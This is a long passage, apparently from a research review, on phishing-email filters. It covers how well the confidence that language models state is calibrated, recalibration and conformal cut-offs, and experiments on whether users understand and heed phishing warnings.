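If 1 percent of the company's emails are phishing, an operator who blocks everything rated above 95 will block some emails that are far more likely to be genuine. Warnings in the band will be right between 1.5 and 16 percent of the time. For the band to cover emails with an actual 60 to 95 percent chance of being phishing, the operator would have to set the cut-offs at ratings of about 99.3 and 99.95. These figures assume that phishing and genuine emails each look the same in the test and in the company, and that only the proportions differ.

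A filter's labels also become less reliable when phishing is rarer. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper about a collection of phishing websites, gives the formula for *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are phishing. If R is the share of phishing that the detector catches, F is the share of genuine cases that it flags, and r is the share of all cases that are phishing, precision is R × r / (R × r + F × (1 − r)). On a test set that was half phishing, APOLLO without link data caught 98.5 percent of the phishing and flagged about 3.7 percent of the genuine mail, so its precision was 96 percent. If only 1 percent of the mail were phishing, its precision would be 21 percent, and about four in five warnings would be on genuine mail.

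Nobody trained GPT-4o on this test set, so its percentages are not based on a known share of phishing that an operator could correct for. The operator has to measure how often each rating is right on the company's own mail.

### What language models' stated confidence is worth

More recent tests give mixed results. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. Three were language models, and the fourth was Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision and a confidence value instead of text. The systems' confidence ratings were off by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. All four caught more than 92 percent of the phishing, but between 29 and 35 percent of the emails they flagged were genuine. The models may do better in a real mail service, because the test gave them only details such as the sender, the subject line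 and a count of spelling errors, not the text of the message, and nobody has documented how the emails were labelled.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, report a much smaller error of 0.03 for GPT-4. Their models read the full text, and the researchers used labelled emails to adjust the confidence values before measuring the error. So good calibration is possible, at least when someone has corrected the confidence values using similar emails.

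Outside email, the quality of the probabilities that models state varies greatly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, whose stated probabilities were nearly all either close to 25 percent or above 80. Within each generation the larger model scored better, which is a problem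 for mail filtering, where the volume of messages favours small, cheap models.

Stronger models can be badly overconfident on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to state the chance for each. For the 87 problems left after an audit, the model's average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems it rated in the eighties and two of the 42 it rated in the fifties. Picking only problems with high ratings favours those the model overrates, and predicting success on a research problem is harder than judging an email. But the pattern resembles that of a filter on unfamiliar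 mail, where higher ratings indicate more risk but the percentages are far off.

A filter's percentage may be unreliable partly because of how models put their confidence into words. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right, but the confidence it states is almost unrelated to that estimate. Steering the activity so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A mail service that rents a model over the internet usually can't access this activity, so it has to use the stated number.

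That number can also be very coarse. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each of about 40,000 emails was phishing. It used only 11 values, none of them between 30 and 70 percent. GPT-4o used ten, with the same gap. So for either model, a lower cut-off of 60 percent gives the same band as one of 40. The Bari researchers' choice between 60 and 70 would matter only if their rule left out emails rated at exactly 70.

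### Recalibration and conformal prediction

The simplest remedy is to correct the percentages with a sample of emails whose true labels are known. *Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a rating of 95 percent (odds of 19 to 1) becomes about 81 percent (odds of about 4.4 to 1). *Platt scaling* can also multiply all the odds by the same factor, which is the correction needed when the share of phishing emails changes.

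In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested temperature scaling and Platt scaling on 11 small models and two multiple-choice tests. Most models stated high confidence whether or not they were accurate. In the most extreme case, a model that was right 25.5 percent of the time had a calibration error of 0.687, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Temperature scaling fails on such a model because it cannot move a confidence rating from one side of 50 percent to the other.

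But Shen also proved that this kind of correction does not change the ranking. For a mail filter, recalibrating is equivalent to moving the cut-offs. It can put the band in the right place, but an accountant's two emails with the same rating will still share a rating afterwards. Shen then looked for a confidence level above which a model could answer alone, with a statistical guarantee that at most 20 percent of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a level, and none did when the limit was 10 percent.

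Recalibration does not need much data. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement. But phishing is rare. If 1 email in 100 is phishing, someone has to label about 5,000 emails to find 50 phishing ones.

*Conformal prediction* avoids this by using only genuine mail. The operator collects emails known to be genuine and counts how many score at least as high as the new email. If 14 of 2,000 do, the new email gets a value of (14 + 1)/(2,000 + 1), or 0.75 percent. An operator who flags only emails with values of 1 percent or less will flag at most 1 percent of genuine mail on average, even if the scores are badly calibrated. This holds only if future genuine mail resembles the collected sample. Bista and colleagues use these values to build a grey zone. Their system passes emails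 above 10 percent, blocks those at or below 0.5 percent and sends the rest to analysts. The value is not the probability that the email is phishing, so cut-offs of 60 and 95 have no meaning here.

Bista and colleagues aimed to flag 1 percent of genuine mail in their test. With an ordinary cut-off, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4 percent, and temperature scaling didn't change this because the model's scores took so few values. Conformal prediction reduced the share of genuine mail flagged to 0.8 percent, but the share of bad mail caught also fell, from 93.8 to 87.5 percent. For GPT-4o, the share of bad mail caught fell from 88.7 to 56.4 percent, which they consider too low to use. Averaging three answers per email, with some randomness switched on, produced finer scores and raised that share to 73.2 percent. About 71 percent of the bad mail was ordinary spam, so the results may not hold for phishing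 alone.

Both remedies depend on the sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that the conformal guarantee weakens when the inputs change. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs to flag 1 percent of genuine mail in older public collections. The same cut-offs flagged between 20.2 and 22.9 percent of genuine mail in a newer collection. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 genuine emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The detectors still ranked the new mail well, and cut-offs chosen on that mail worked.

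Hakim and colleagues' own detector scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing and uses genuine mail only to set the cut-off. It flagged 5.4 percent of the genuine mail, which is much better but still over five times the target. An organisation with its own labelled genuine mail can stay close to the target using an ordinary detector. A company should therefore set its cut-offs on its own recent mail and recheck them whenever the model or the prompt changes.

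### Errors outside the band

Even a perfectly calibrated filter makes errors that no reviewer sees. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 emails are phishing. The filter gives 20 emails a 99 percent chance of being phishing and blocks them, gives 50 an 80 percent chance and sends them to reviewers, and gives the other 9,930 a 0.4 percent chance and delivers them. About 20 phishing emails are blocked, 40 go to reviewers and 40 are delivered without a warning, so reviewers who make no mistakes still stop only half of the 80 that the filter didn't block.

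When the filter is overconfident, more of its mistakes fall at the two ends of the scale, where it acts alone. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves a condition for avoiding this. Raising the confidence a system needs before it acts alone never lowers the accuracy of its automatic decisions if, and only if, the decisions each increase removes are no more accurate on average than those that remain. In Doku's experiments with film recommendations, once users' tastes had changed, a confidence measure based on the amount of past data broke this condition as often as random selection did. Phishing also changes over time, as attackers try to get past the filter.

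An attacker only has to get a message's rating below the lower cut-off, which doesn't require making it look genuine to the filter. The thief who wrote to the accountant could paste several paragraphs of harmless business text under the payment request. Hakim and colleagues explain that a detector which summarises the whole email as one set of numbers averages over all its text, so the padding dilutes the suspicious part. If the rating drops from 80 to 55, the warning disappears. Such tricks also undo calibration, because emails rated at 55 percent now include attacks designed to get that rating.

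Hakim and colleagues also scored segments of about 500 characters separately and used the highest score, which protected against the padding. Another disguise, having a language model rewrite the phishing emails, did not help them evade detectors that compare meaning instead of exact wording.

Reviewers judge only the mail inside the band, so their decisions can't show how much phishing scores below it. To find out, the company has to check a random sample of the mail that the filter handled alone. In the example above, 1,000 of the delivered emails would contain about four phishing messages, so a small sample could easily contain none.

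## Understanding a warning and heeding it

*APOLLO* attributes the continued success of phishing to users' failure to understand warnings. This assumes that people obey warnings they understand and ignore those they don't. Experiments going back to 2006 show that neither is reliably true.

*Comprehension* means knowing what a warning says and why it appeared. *Heeding* means doing what it advises, whatever the reason and whether or not the warning is correct. Researchers measure comprehension by asking people what they think a warning meant, and heeding by watching what they do. They usually report heeding as the *click-through rate*, the share of displayed warnings after which the user goes on to the flagged link, so a low rate means that most warnings were heeded.

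The accountant might understand that the filter has flagged the email as possible fraud and still pay the new account because the supplier's name is familiar. Or the accountant might mistake the warning for a technical fault and close the email, which would keep the company's money safe.

### Passive and active warnings in the laboratory

Early phishing tools mostly relied on passive signals in a browser toolbar. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises two 2006 experiments on them by Wu and colleagues. In one, 30 people role-played while using toolbars that displayed phishing warnings, and 20 of them fell for at least one attack. In the other, ten people got a warning box that they had to respond to before continuing. None of them gave their details to the fake PayPal site, but four fell for a fake wish-list site. According to Egelman and colleagues, many toolbar users never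 noticed the signals, and others didn't believe them because the site looked trustworthy, though people who disbelieve a warning may have understood it quite well.

Egelman and colleagues then compared active and passive warnings directly. In 2007 they invited 60 people in Pittsburgh to what they called a study of online shopping. The participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them a phishing email that claimed to be from the shop and threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The timing made the emails very convincing, and 58 of the 60 clicked at least one link.

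| Warning | Participants | Clicked a phishing link | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning at all, partly because of how the popup worked. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people in this group missed it at least once, and two never saw it.

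Both active warnings helped, though Firefox's helped far more. Participants used the browser they already had, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of person who chose Firefox. Egelman and colleagues found no difference between the groups in hours spent online or emails received.

Many of the people who heeded a warning had not understood it. All 20 Firefox users left the fake sites, but only 13 had read a whole warning, and three could not say correctly what it meant. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window without reading the warning, then went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before giving up, and both thought the website was broken. They did not give away their passwords because the warning blocked the site by default.

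Even people who recognised the site as dangerous often misunderstood the attack. Of those who heeded the warning, 32 percent expected to lose their order as a result, because they still believed Amazon or eBay had sent the email. The researchers asked 25 participants how the fake link had reached them, and only three realised that the sender had no connection to the shops.

Other participants understood the warning and gave away their details anyway. In the passive group, three people understood the popup, but only one person heeded it. Two people who ignored the active warning in Internet Explorer said they trusted it but didn't think it was serious. One reasoned that if the site were really dangerous, there would be no option to proceed. Among Internet Explorer users, those with more technical experience were more likely to ignore the warnings.

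Participants who could say what phishing is were more likely to heed the warnings, with a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Trusting a warning was more strongly correlated with heeding it, at 0.76, and all but three of the people who ignored a warning said they had not trusted it. They gave this reason afterwards, and some may have been justifying themselves. Even so, an accountant who understands a warning but thinks the filter is wrong again is probably a more common problem than one who doesn't understand it.

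### Browser warnings in everyday use

People in a laboratory may take risks that they would avoid at home. Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using data that Firefox and Chrome collect from users who agree to share it. In May and June 2013 they recorded what people did after more than 25 million security warnings. The phishing warnings were all active, and users clicked through 9.1 percent of them in Firefox and 18.0 percent in Chrome, and heeded the rest.

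More people got past Chrome's phishing warning than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt think Firefox's page may have been more frightening, or its users more cautious.

People with more technical knowledge again did not seem more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings and 31.0 percent of Chrome's, compared with 8.9 and 17.9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, but they did not test whether the Linux users were more skilled.

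Click counts don't measure comprehension. Akhawe and Felt point out that someone who clicks through a warning may not have read it, or may have read it and concluded that it was a mistake. Similarly, some people who turn back may have understood the danger, while others may have thought the site was down, like the two users in Pittsburgh.

Encryption warnings give a little more insight into what people take in. A browser shows one when it cannot verify a website's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection but often means only that the site is set up badly. Users clicked through 33.0 percent of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome. Chrome's warning described the particular problem, and users clicked through 57.4 percent of warnings about an expired certificate and 81.8 percent of those about a certificate signed by an untrusted issuer. Akhawe and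 Felt take this difference as a sign that people were paying attention. If so, users did not draw the conclusion that Chrome's designers intended, because Chrome ranked an untrusted issuer as the more serious problem.

*Improving SSL Warnings: Comprehension and Adherence* (2015), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, describes Google's later attempt to get more people to understand and heed this kind of warning. They tested a redesign with short surveys and a field experiment in Chrome. People still did not understand the warning well, but nearly 30 percent more users chose the safe option, which Felt and colleagues attribute to a design that made this option stand out visually. A designer can therefore get more people to heed a warning without much improving their understanding of it. Chrome adopted the new warning.

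### Warnings inside the email

A browser warning appears after the user has clicked the link, when the only step left is to enter information on the fake page. A mail filter can warn earlier, while the recipient is still reading. Many mail programs do this with a passive banner above the message, which can be some distance from the dangerous link.

Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested alternatives to banner warnings on 701 people. They put the warning next to the link and showed it when the user hovered over the link. In some versions they also disabled the link in the email, so anyone who wanted to continue had to click the real web address shown in the warning. Warnings at the link led to fewer clicks on phishing links than banners did, and the versions with the disabled link worked best.

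In a larger experiment, *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues measured how much such restrictions add to a plain warning. They asked 1,320 people to go through an inbox of 15 emails, three of them phishing, and report whether the links worked. One group saw no warnings. The others saw the message "This link might be dangerous!" when they pointed at a phishing link. Some of them also had to wait two to five seconds before the link worked, some could open it only by clicking the address inside the warning, and some had both restrictions.

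| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5 percent |
| Plain warning | about 58 percent |
| With a delay | about 47 percent |
| Only the address in the warning works | about 42 percent |
| Both restrictions | 37.5 percent |

The three middle figures follow from the averages that Petelka and colleagues report for larger sets of groups. In one place they give 42.1 percent for the plain warning, but this figure does not fit the averages and may belong to the row below the delay. The length of the delay made no significant difference.

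Every warned group read nearly the same words, so the drop from about 58 to 37.5 percent did not come from telling people more about the danger. The restrictions may have led people to think harder about what they already knew. With a delay, they kept the mouse on a phishing link for about 2.1 seconds instead of 1.8. In a preliminary survey of 485 people, Petelka and colleagues varied terms such as "unsafe", "high-risk" and "dangerous". "Dangerous" led the most people to interpret the warning correctly, but no combination of terms significantly changed how likely people said they were to click.

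The restrictions also caused some misunderstandings. Two participants took the delay for a security check and assumed the link was safe once it became active. Three others thought the warning had blocked the link altogether, a mistake that does no harm if the email is phishing.

The click-through rates are probably too high. The participants' task was to find out whether links worked, and 59 percent said they clicked because they felt safe in a research study. For ethical reasons, the phishing links led to the companies' real websites, which made the warning seem wrong to anyone who clicked, and 131 people mentioned this. The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, since all the groups worked under the same conditions.

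The comparison also gives a rough value for the miss rate m in the cut-off formulas. We can estimate m by dividing the click-through rate with a warning by the rate without one, because the formulas compare review with delivery without a warning, and even people who saw no warning left 12.5 percent of the phishing links unclicked. This gives 58/87.5, or about two thirds, for the plain warning and 37.5/87.5, or 43 percent, for the warning with both restrictions. Whether the restricted warning is worth showing also depends on the wrong-refusal rate f, and in this experiment the restrictions reduced clicks on a wrongly flagged link too.

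When a warning appears also matters. In *Enhancing Phishing Defenses*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025) showed 900 people warnings either before or after they opened a suspicious email. The click-through rate was significantly lower when people had already read the email. This may seem surprising, since an early warning gives people more time to become suspicious.

*How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* (Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn) suggests an explanation. In January 2023, the researchers interviewed 18 people at the University of Luxembourg and showed them pictures of a fake LinkedIn email and login page with various warnings. Some participants dismissed a warning beside the link in the email but heeded the one on the login page. When looking at the email, one woman said she didn't know what would happen if she clicked. When she saw the login page, she explained correctly that it might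 be a copy meant to collect her password. People seem to take a warning more seriously once they can picture what they might lose. The accountant may therefore pay more attention to a warning that appears when they try to enter the new bank account than to one that appears when the email arrives.

### Warnings that give reasons

If poor comprehension were the main problem, telling people why the system suspects a message should help a great deal. *Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks* (Desolda, Ardito and colleagues, 2023) describes warnings designed to name a website's most suspicious feature. The researchers compared them with the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge in a remote survey of 150 people, who found most of the explanations understandable and familiar. The researchers are more cautious about behaviour, writing only that the explanations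 showed "some potential" to keep people away from malicious sites.

The 900-person experiment by Greco and colleagues provides stronger evidence on behaviour, because participants who got an explanation clicked on fewer phishing links. They may have clicked less because they understood more. But an explanation also makes a warning longer and perhaps more convincing, and a recipient may think "they must have checked" without following the reason. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare a true explanation with an irrelevant one of the same length.

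In the company study *Phishing in Organizations*, however, which involved more than 14,000 people, warnings with a list of reasons were not significantly more effective than those without one, Pham and colleagues report. Paid volunteers in an online experiment probably read more carefully than employees with a full inbox. One of the Luxembourg interviewees said, "I don't have time to read things." For a company writing its own warnings, the workplace result should count for more, though it applies only to the lists used in that study, and better explanations might help.

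*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025) contains the most detailed measurements of comprehension. Its system, PhishXplain, runs after a browser has flagged a website. A small language model on the user's computer searches the page's code for up to four warning signs from a fixed list of 26, such as spelling errors or a request for sensitive information. It fills in a prepared sentence about each sign, and the user sees these sentences beside a picture of the page with the suspicious parts outlined. In a month-long trial, the system produced explanations for about 94 percent of 7,091 phishing sites. In a check of 500 sites, 96 percent of the warning signs it named were correct.

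Saha Roy and colleagues then showed 150 people four phishing sites. Half got PhishXplain's explanations and half got a standard browser warning without reasons. Everyone had to say why each site was suspicious. The group with explanations named 9.2 correct signs on average, and the other group named 6.2. Participants could look at the warning again before answering, and the explanations contained the answers, so this gap is not very informative. The more interesting result is that people with the standard warning found about six signs without any help.

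In a better test of what people had learned, all participants then judged pictures of eight new websites without any warnings. The group that had seen explanations correctly identified 87 percent of the phishing sites, compared with 60 percent in the other group. That group also did better on the genuine sites, at 74 percent compared with 65, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. People who knew little about security at the start gained most. Their average score rose from 5.0 to 6.8 out of eight, while experts scored 7.3 with standard warnings and 7.5 with explanations.

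Explanations can teach people to recognise phishing, at least for a few minutes and for the kinds of signs they have just seen. Saha Roy and colleagues deliberately chose new phishing sites with the same signs as those in the explanations. They never gave participants the chance to go past a warning, so the study is evidence about comprehension and judgement, but not about whether people heed warnings.

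### Mistaking the source of a warning

Pham and colleagues used warnings unusually close to those of the grey zone. They told participants about an imaginary browser extension that displays a warning when it cannot decide whether a site is safe, and the warning's headline called the login only "potentially deceptive". The interviews cannot show how common a reaction is, because only 18 people took part and 11 had a technical background. But they revealed a kind of misunderstanding that counting clicks would miss.

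When the warning appeared beside the login field on a fake LinkedIn page, one participant believed that LinkedIn had put it there. He trusted the page more as a result, saying that he felt safe because the warning showed that LinkedIn cared about security. Two others suspected that the warning was part of the scam. Moving it to the corner of the browser window, where it overlapped the browser's own buttons, removed this doubt, but participants said they were more likely to overlook it there or mistake it for an advertisement.

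A prominent warning can also draw attention away from better evidence. One participant studied the link the warning pointed to and only later noticed that the email had come from a Gmail address instead of a LinkedIn one. An explanation that names a single suspicious feature could have the same effect on the accountant, who might check the link carefully and never think to phone the supplier.

Several participants understood the warning but objected to it. The one who had missed the Gmail address found the detailed version patronising and preferred a short reminder. Others wanted the full explanation first and the short version once they were used to it. A mail service that lengthens its warnings to help beginners may therefore lose the attention of people who already know what phishing is.

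### Whether most users fail to understand

The claim that most users do not understand phishing warnings is true of some warnings but not others. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 27 of the 47 people who noticed a warning (57 percent) knew that it concerned giving information to fraudulent websites, although the separate figures for the three warnings add up to 30. By those separate figures, 17 of 20 people understood Firefox's active warning, about half understood Internet Explorer's active warning, and three of the eight who saw its passive warning understood it. Chrome's redesigned encryption warning remained hard to understand, but it deals with a more technical problem. Most users probably do understand an active phishing warning written in plain language, and the survey of explained warnings by Desolda and colleagues also suggests this.

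The claim holds up better if understanding includes knowing how the attack works. Hardly any of the participants in Pittsburgh realised that a stranger had sent the emails, although that was in 2007 and people have heard a lot more about phishing since then. An active warning on a website can protect people who don't realise this, because they only have to leave. The misunderstanding is a more serious problem when the warning is inside an email, because someone who still believes that the shop sent the message may look for another way to do what it asks.

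Even when people understand warnings poorly, that may not be why phishing succeeds. Firefox's warning stopped people who had not read it, and Chrome's redesigned encryption warning kept more people safe without making clear to them what was wrong. A phishing email that scores below the lower cut-off arrives without any warning.

A warning about an email in the grey zone also has to convey that it may be wrong. The participant in Pittsburgh thought the danger "couldn't be that bad" because the warning gave an option to proceed. This was a mistake, since the site was on a list of confirmed phishing sites. The same inference would be partly right for a grey-zone email, because the filter leaves the choice to the recipient when its classification is uncertain.

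A recipient may understand a warning fully and still be unable to decide whether an email is genuine. One participant in the experiment by Petelka and colleagues read the warning, found the address "westernunion-pay.com" and thought it looked suspicious, "but for all I know, that's their actual website." This person understood the warning and looked in the right place, but didn't know whether the address belonged to Western Union, and neither the warning nor the email contained that information.

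## Telling true alarms from false ones

The person who could not say whether "westernunion-pay.com" belonged to Western Union understood the warning, but the company could learn nothing from their decision that it didn't already know from the filter's score. Deferring to recipients adds information only if they show *discrimination*, meaning that they heed correct warnings more often than false ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines appropriate reliance in much the same way.

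Suppose a filter gives each of 100 emails an 80 percent chance of being phishing, and 80 of them are. A recipient heeds 90 of the warnings and overrides ten. If eight of those ten emails are phishing, the recipient might as well have picked them at random. If only one is, the recipient had information that the filter lacked. Researchers can't distinguish such knowledge from general caution by counting only clicks on phishing links, because both lower the count. Yet tests of warnings often leave out false alarms, as Desolda and colleagues complain.

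### Sensitivity and the criterion

*Signal detection theory* separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. It assumes that every email strikes the reader as more or less suspicious. Genuine emails scatter around one average level of suspicion in a bell curve, and phishing emails scatter around a higher average with the same spread. The reader refuses every email above some personal limit, the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

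d′ = z(share of phishing refused) − z(share of genuine mail refused)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, 98 percent about 2 and 16 percent about −1. Someone who refuses 84 percent of phishing and 16 percent of genuine mail has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A more nervous colleague who refuses 98 percent of phishing and 50 percent of genuine mail has a d′ of 2 − 0 = 2. Both are equally good at telling phishing from genuine mail, but the colleague has a lower criterion and loses far more genuine mail.

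The two shares in the formula are 1 − m and f, so d′ is above zero exactly when m + f is below 1, which is also the condition for a review to have any value. The band from 60 to 95 percent requires a reviewer who correctly judges 78 percent of each kind of email, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5.

Incentives can change how readily people report emails without making them better at recognising phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment by Jensen, Wright and colleagues on rewards and punishments for reporting phishing. Rewards increased both correct and false reports, and punishments reduced both. A company that counted only correct reports could mistake the effect of rewards for an improvement in its staff's ability to recognise phishing.

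### What people can do without a warning

People are fairly good at spotting phishing when asked to look for it. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, used ChatGPT 5.2 to help write office emails for an invented energy company, mostly in pairs of one genuine and one phishing message about the same business. Thirty people took a short course on nine warning signs and then classified the emails without a filter's help. On the 146 emails in the analysis, they recognised 74.7 percent of the phishing and 88.8 percent of the genuine mail, for a d′ of about 1.9. On the emails about finance and supplier invoices, which were the closest to the accountant's, the figures were 72.5 and 86.7 percent, for a d′ of 1.7.

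That would be enough for a band from 60 to 95 percent if people judged the mail inside it as well as they judge mail in general, but they probably don't. Winokur and colleagues counted six features in each email, including links, urgent language and outside senders. Each additional feature lowered the odds of a correct judgement on genuine mail by about a third and raised them on phishing by nearly half. Filters rely on many of the same features, so the genuine emails in the grey zone are likely to have unusually many of them, while the phishing emails there have fewer than the ones the filter blocks, which makes both harder for people to judge correctly.

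Outside email, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Working alone, people got only 19.3 percent of those 76 right, so handing over the uncertain cases gave them many questions that they couldn't answer either. One form of help from the model, called "top-2 assistance", raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right. On the items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

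Security professionals have done moderately well on mail that a system had already flagged. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono, who works at Microsoft, told 56 analysts that the product's "malicious" verdicts were right 80 percent of the time, the same figure as the accountant's rating. The analysts accepted 88 percent of the correct verdicts and 54 percent of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.1. Analysts who never saw a verdict had a d′ of about 1.0 on the same types of email. The scoring gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, which encouraged everyone to call emails malicious. With A = 5.3B, judgements of this quality are worth having when the chance that an email is malicious is between about 76 and 95 percent. However, these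 analysts were professionals who could see the full email headers and screenshots of the linked pages.

The people in NEST-Phish had only a limited sense of when they might be wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 80.1 when they were right and 70.3 when they were wrong. Someone who feels 70 percent sure of a mistaken judgement has little reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

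### Three warnings, one of them false

Cau and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the grey zone, because it tested ordinary users with active warnings and included a false alarm. They asked 750 people to play Alice, an office worker trying out a new email program, and to read her emails and try the links. Nobody mentioned security. Two of the 14 emails were phishing. One linked to a string of numbers instead of Instagram's address, and the other linked to an address that imitated Amazon's. A warning appeared when someone clicked either link. It also appeared for a genuine Facebook email whose "protect your account" link led to Facebook.

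Every warning included an explanation. A *feature-based* explanation pointed to something suspicious, such as the string of numbers, and described the danger. A *counterfactual* one described how the email would have looked if it had been safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, two language models from 2024, each wrote a set in both styles, and 150 people saw each set. The remaining 150 came from an earlier experiment in which experts had written the feature-based explanations.

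Cau and colleagues report percentages only, but the counts in this table reproduce them, along with the results of their statistical tests:

| Explanation by a language model | Email | Warnings shown | Clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Phishing | 426 | 47 (11.0 percent) |
| Feature-based | Genuine | 192 | 27 (14.1 percent) |
| Counterfactual | Phishing | 432 | 52 (12.0 percent) |
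| Counterfactual | Genuine | 190 | 19 (10.0 percent) |

Everyone who saw a warning had already clicked the link, so the click-through rate on phishing is the miss rate m without adjustment. The wrong-refusal rate f is the share of people who turned back from the genuine link. For feature-based explanations, m + f is 0.110 + 0.859 = 0.97, and d′ is about 0.15. For counterfactual ones, m + f is 0.120 + 0.900 = 1.02, and d′ is about −0.11, because people overrode the true alarms slightly more often than the false one. Neither d′ differs reliably from zero. If we treat every warning as a separate observation, the 95 percent range for the feature-based d′ runs from about −0.1 to 0.4.

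Nearly nine in ten people obeyed the warning, whether it was right or wrong. It worked as a soft block, turning most people away from the page but letting a few continue. At a rating of 80 percent, people who ignored the warning with the feature-based explanations would have opened about three phishing emails for every genuine one.

With these error rates, the cut-off formulas leave almost no range in which asking the recipient is worthwhile. When A = 5.3B, the range is only 84 to 87 percent at the feature-based error rates, and there is none at the counterfactual ones. In the earlier example of 100 emails rated at 80 percent, with B at $100 and A at $500, recipients with the feature-based error rates would miss 8.8 phishing emails and refuse 17.2 genuine ones, at a total cost of about $9,480. Delivering all 100 without a warning would cost $8,000.

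Cau and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations where false alarms are a serious problem, because fewer people clicked through the false alarm when given them (10.0 percent compared with 14.1). But they also explain in their method that a higher click-through rate is better on a false alarm, since it means that people noticed the mistake. By that standard the counterfactual explanations did worse, although this difference was not statistically significant either.

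Claude's feature-based warnings were the most promising set. People clicked through 7.5 percent of those on phishing and, by the same reconstruction, 13.7 percent of those on the genuine email, which gives a d′ of about 0.35. That is far below 1.5, and it could be luck because it is the best result from several sets.

### Clear warnings and correct decisions

Participants rated Llama's warnings as significantly easier to understand than the experts' warnings, but Llama's warnings did not protect people better. With Llama's feature-based explanations, the click-through rate was 14.6 percent on phishing and 14.4 percent on the genuine email. Cau and colleagues call this a "Readability-Security Paradox" and suggest that Llama's tone was too neutral to frighten people. The name is too strong for the data, because the difference from Claude on phishing was not significant (p = 0.084). But the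 result does show that a warning can be easy to understand without helping people tell phishing from genuine mail.

People who said they understood the warnings better may even have been more likely to obey the false one. With Claude's explanations, each additional point on a five-point scale of self-reported understanding was associated with roughly half the odds of clicking through on the genuine email. Cau and colleagues describe understanding as protective, which is true for phishing, but on a genuine email it means that the explanation deterred people from doing something safe. They tested a great many such relationships, so this result needs replicating.

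The instructions to the language models may explain why the reasons didn't help. The models were told to name the most relevant phishing feature, then the hazard, then the consequences of an attack (or, in the counterfactual version, what a safe email would have looked like). A model that follows these instructions will argue against an email even when it is genuine. Llama's feature-based warning on the genuine email showed the full link, which began with Facebook's real address, but described it as an imitation. Anyone who knew how to read a web address could have seen that the warning was wrong, yet about 86 percent of those who saw it turned back.

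APOLLO's first prompt, which Cau and colleagues also reprint, asks the model for features that could indicate either danger or legitimacy. A warning could show both. For the Facebook email, it might say that the wording resembles a common scam but the link leads to Facebook's own site. Neither Bari study tested such a warning.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

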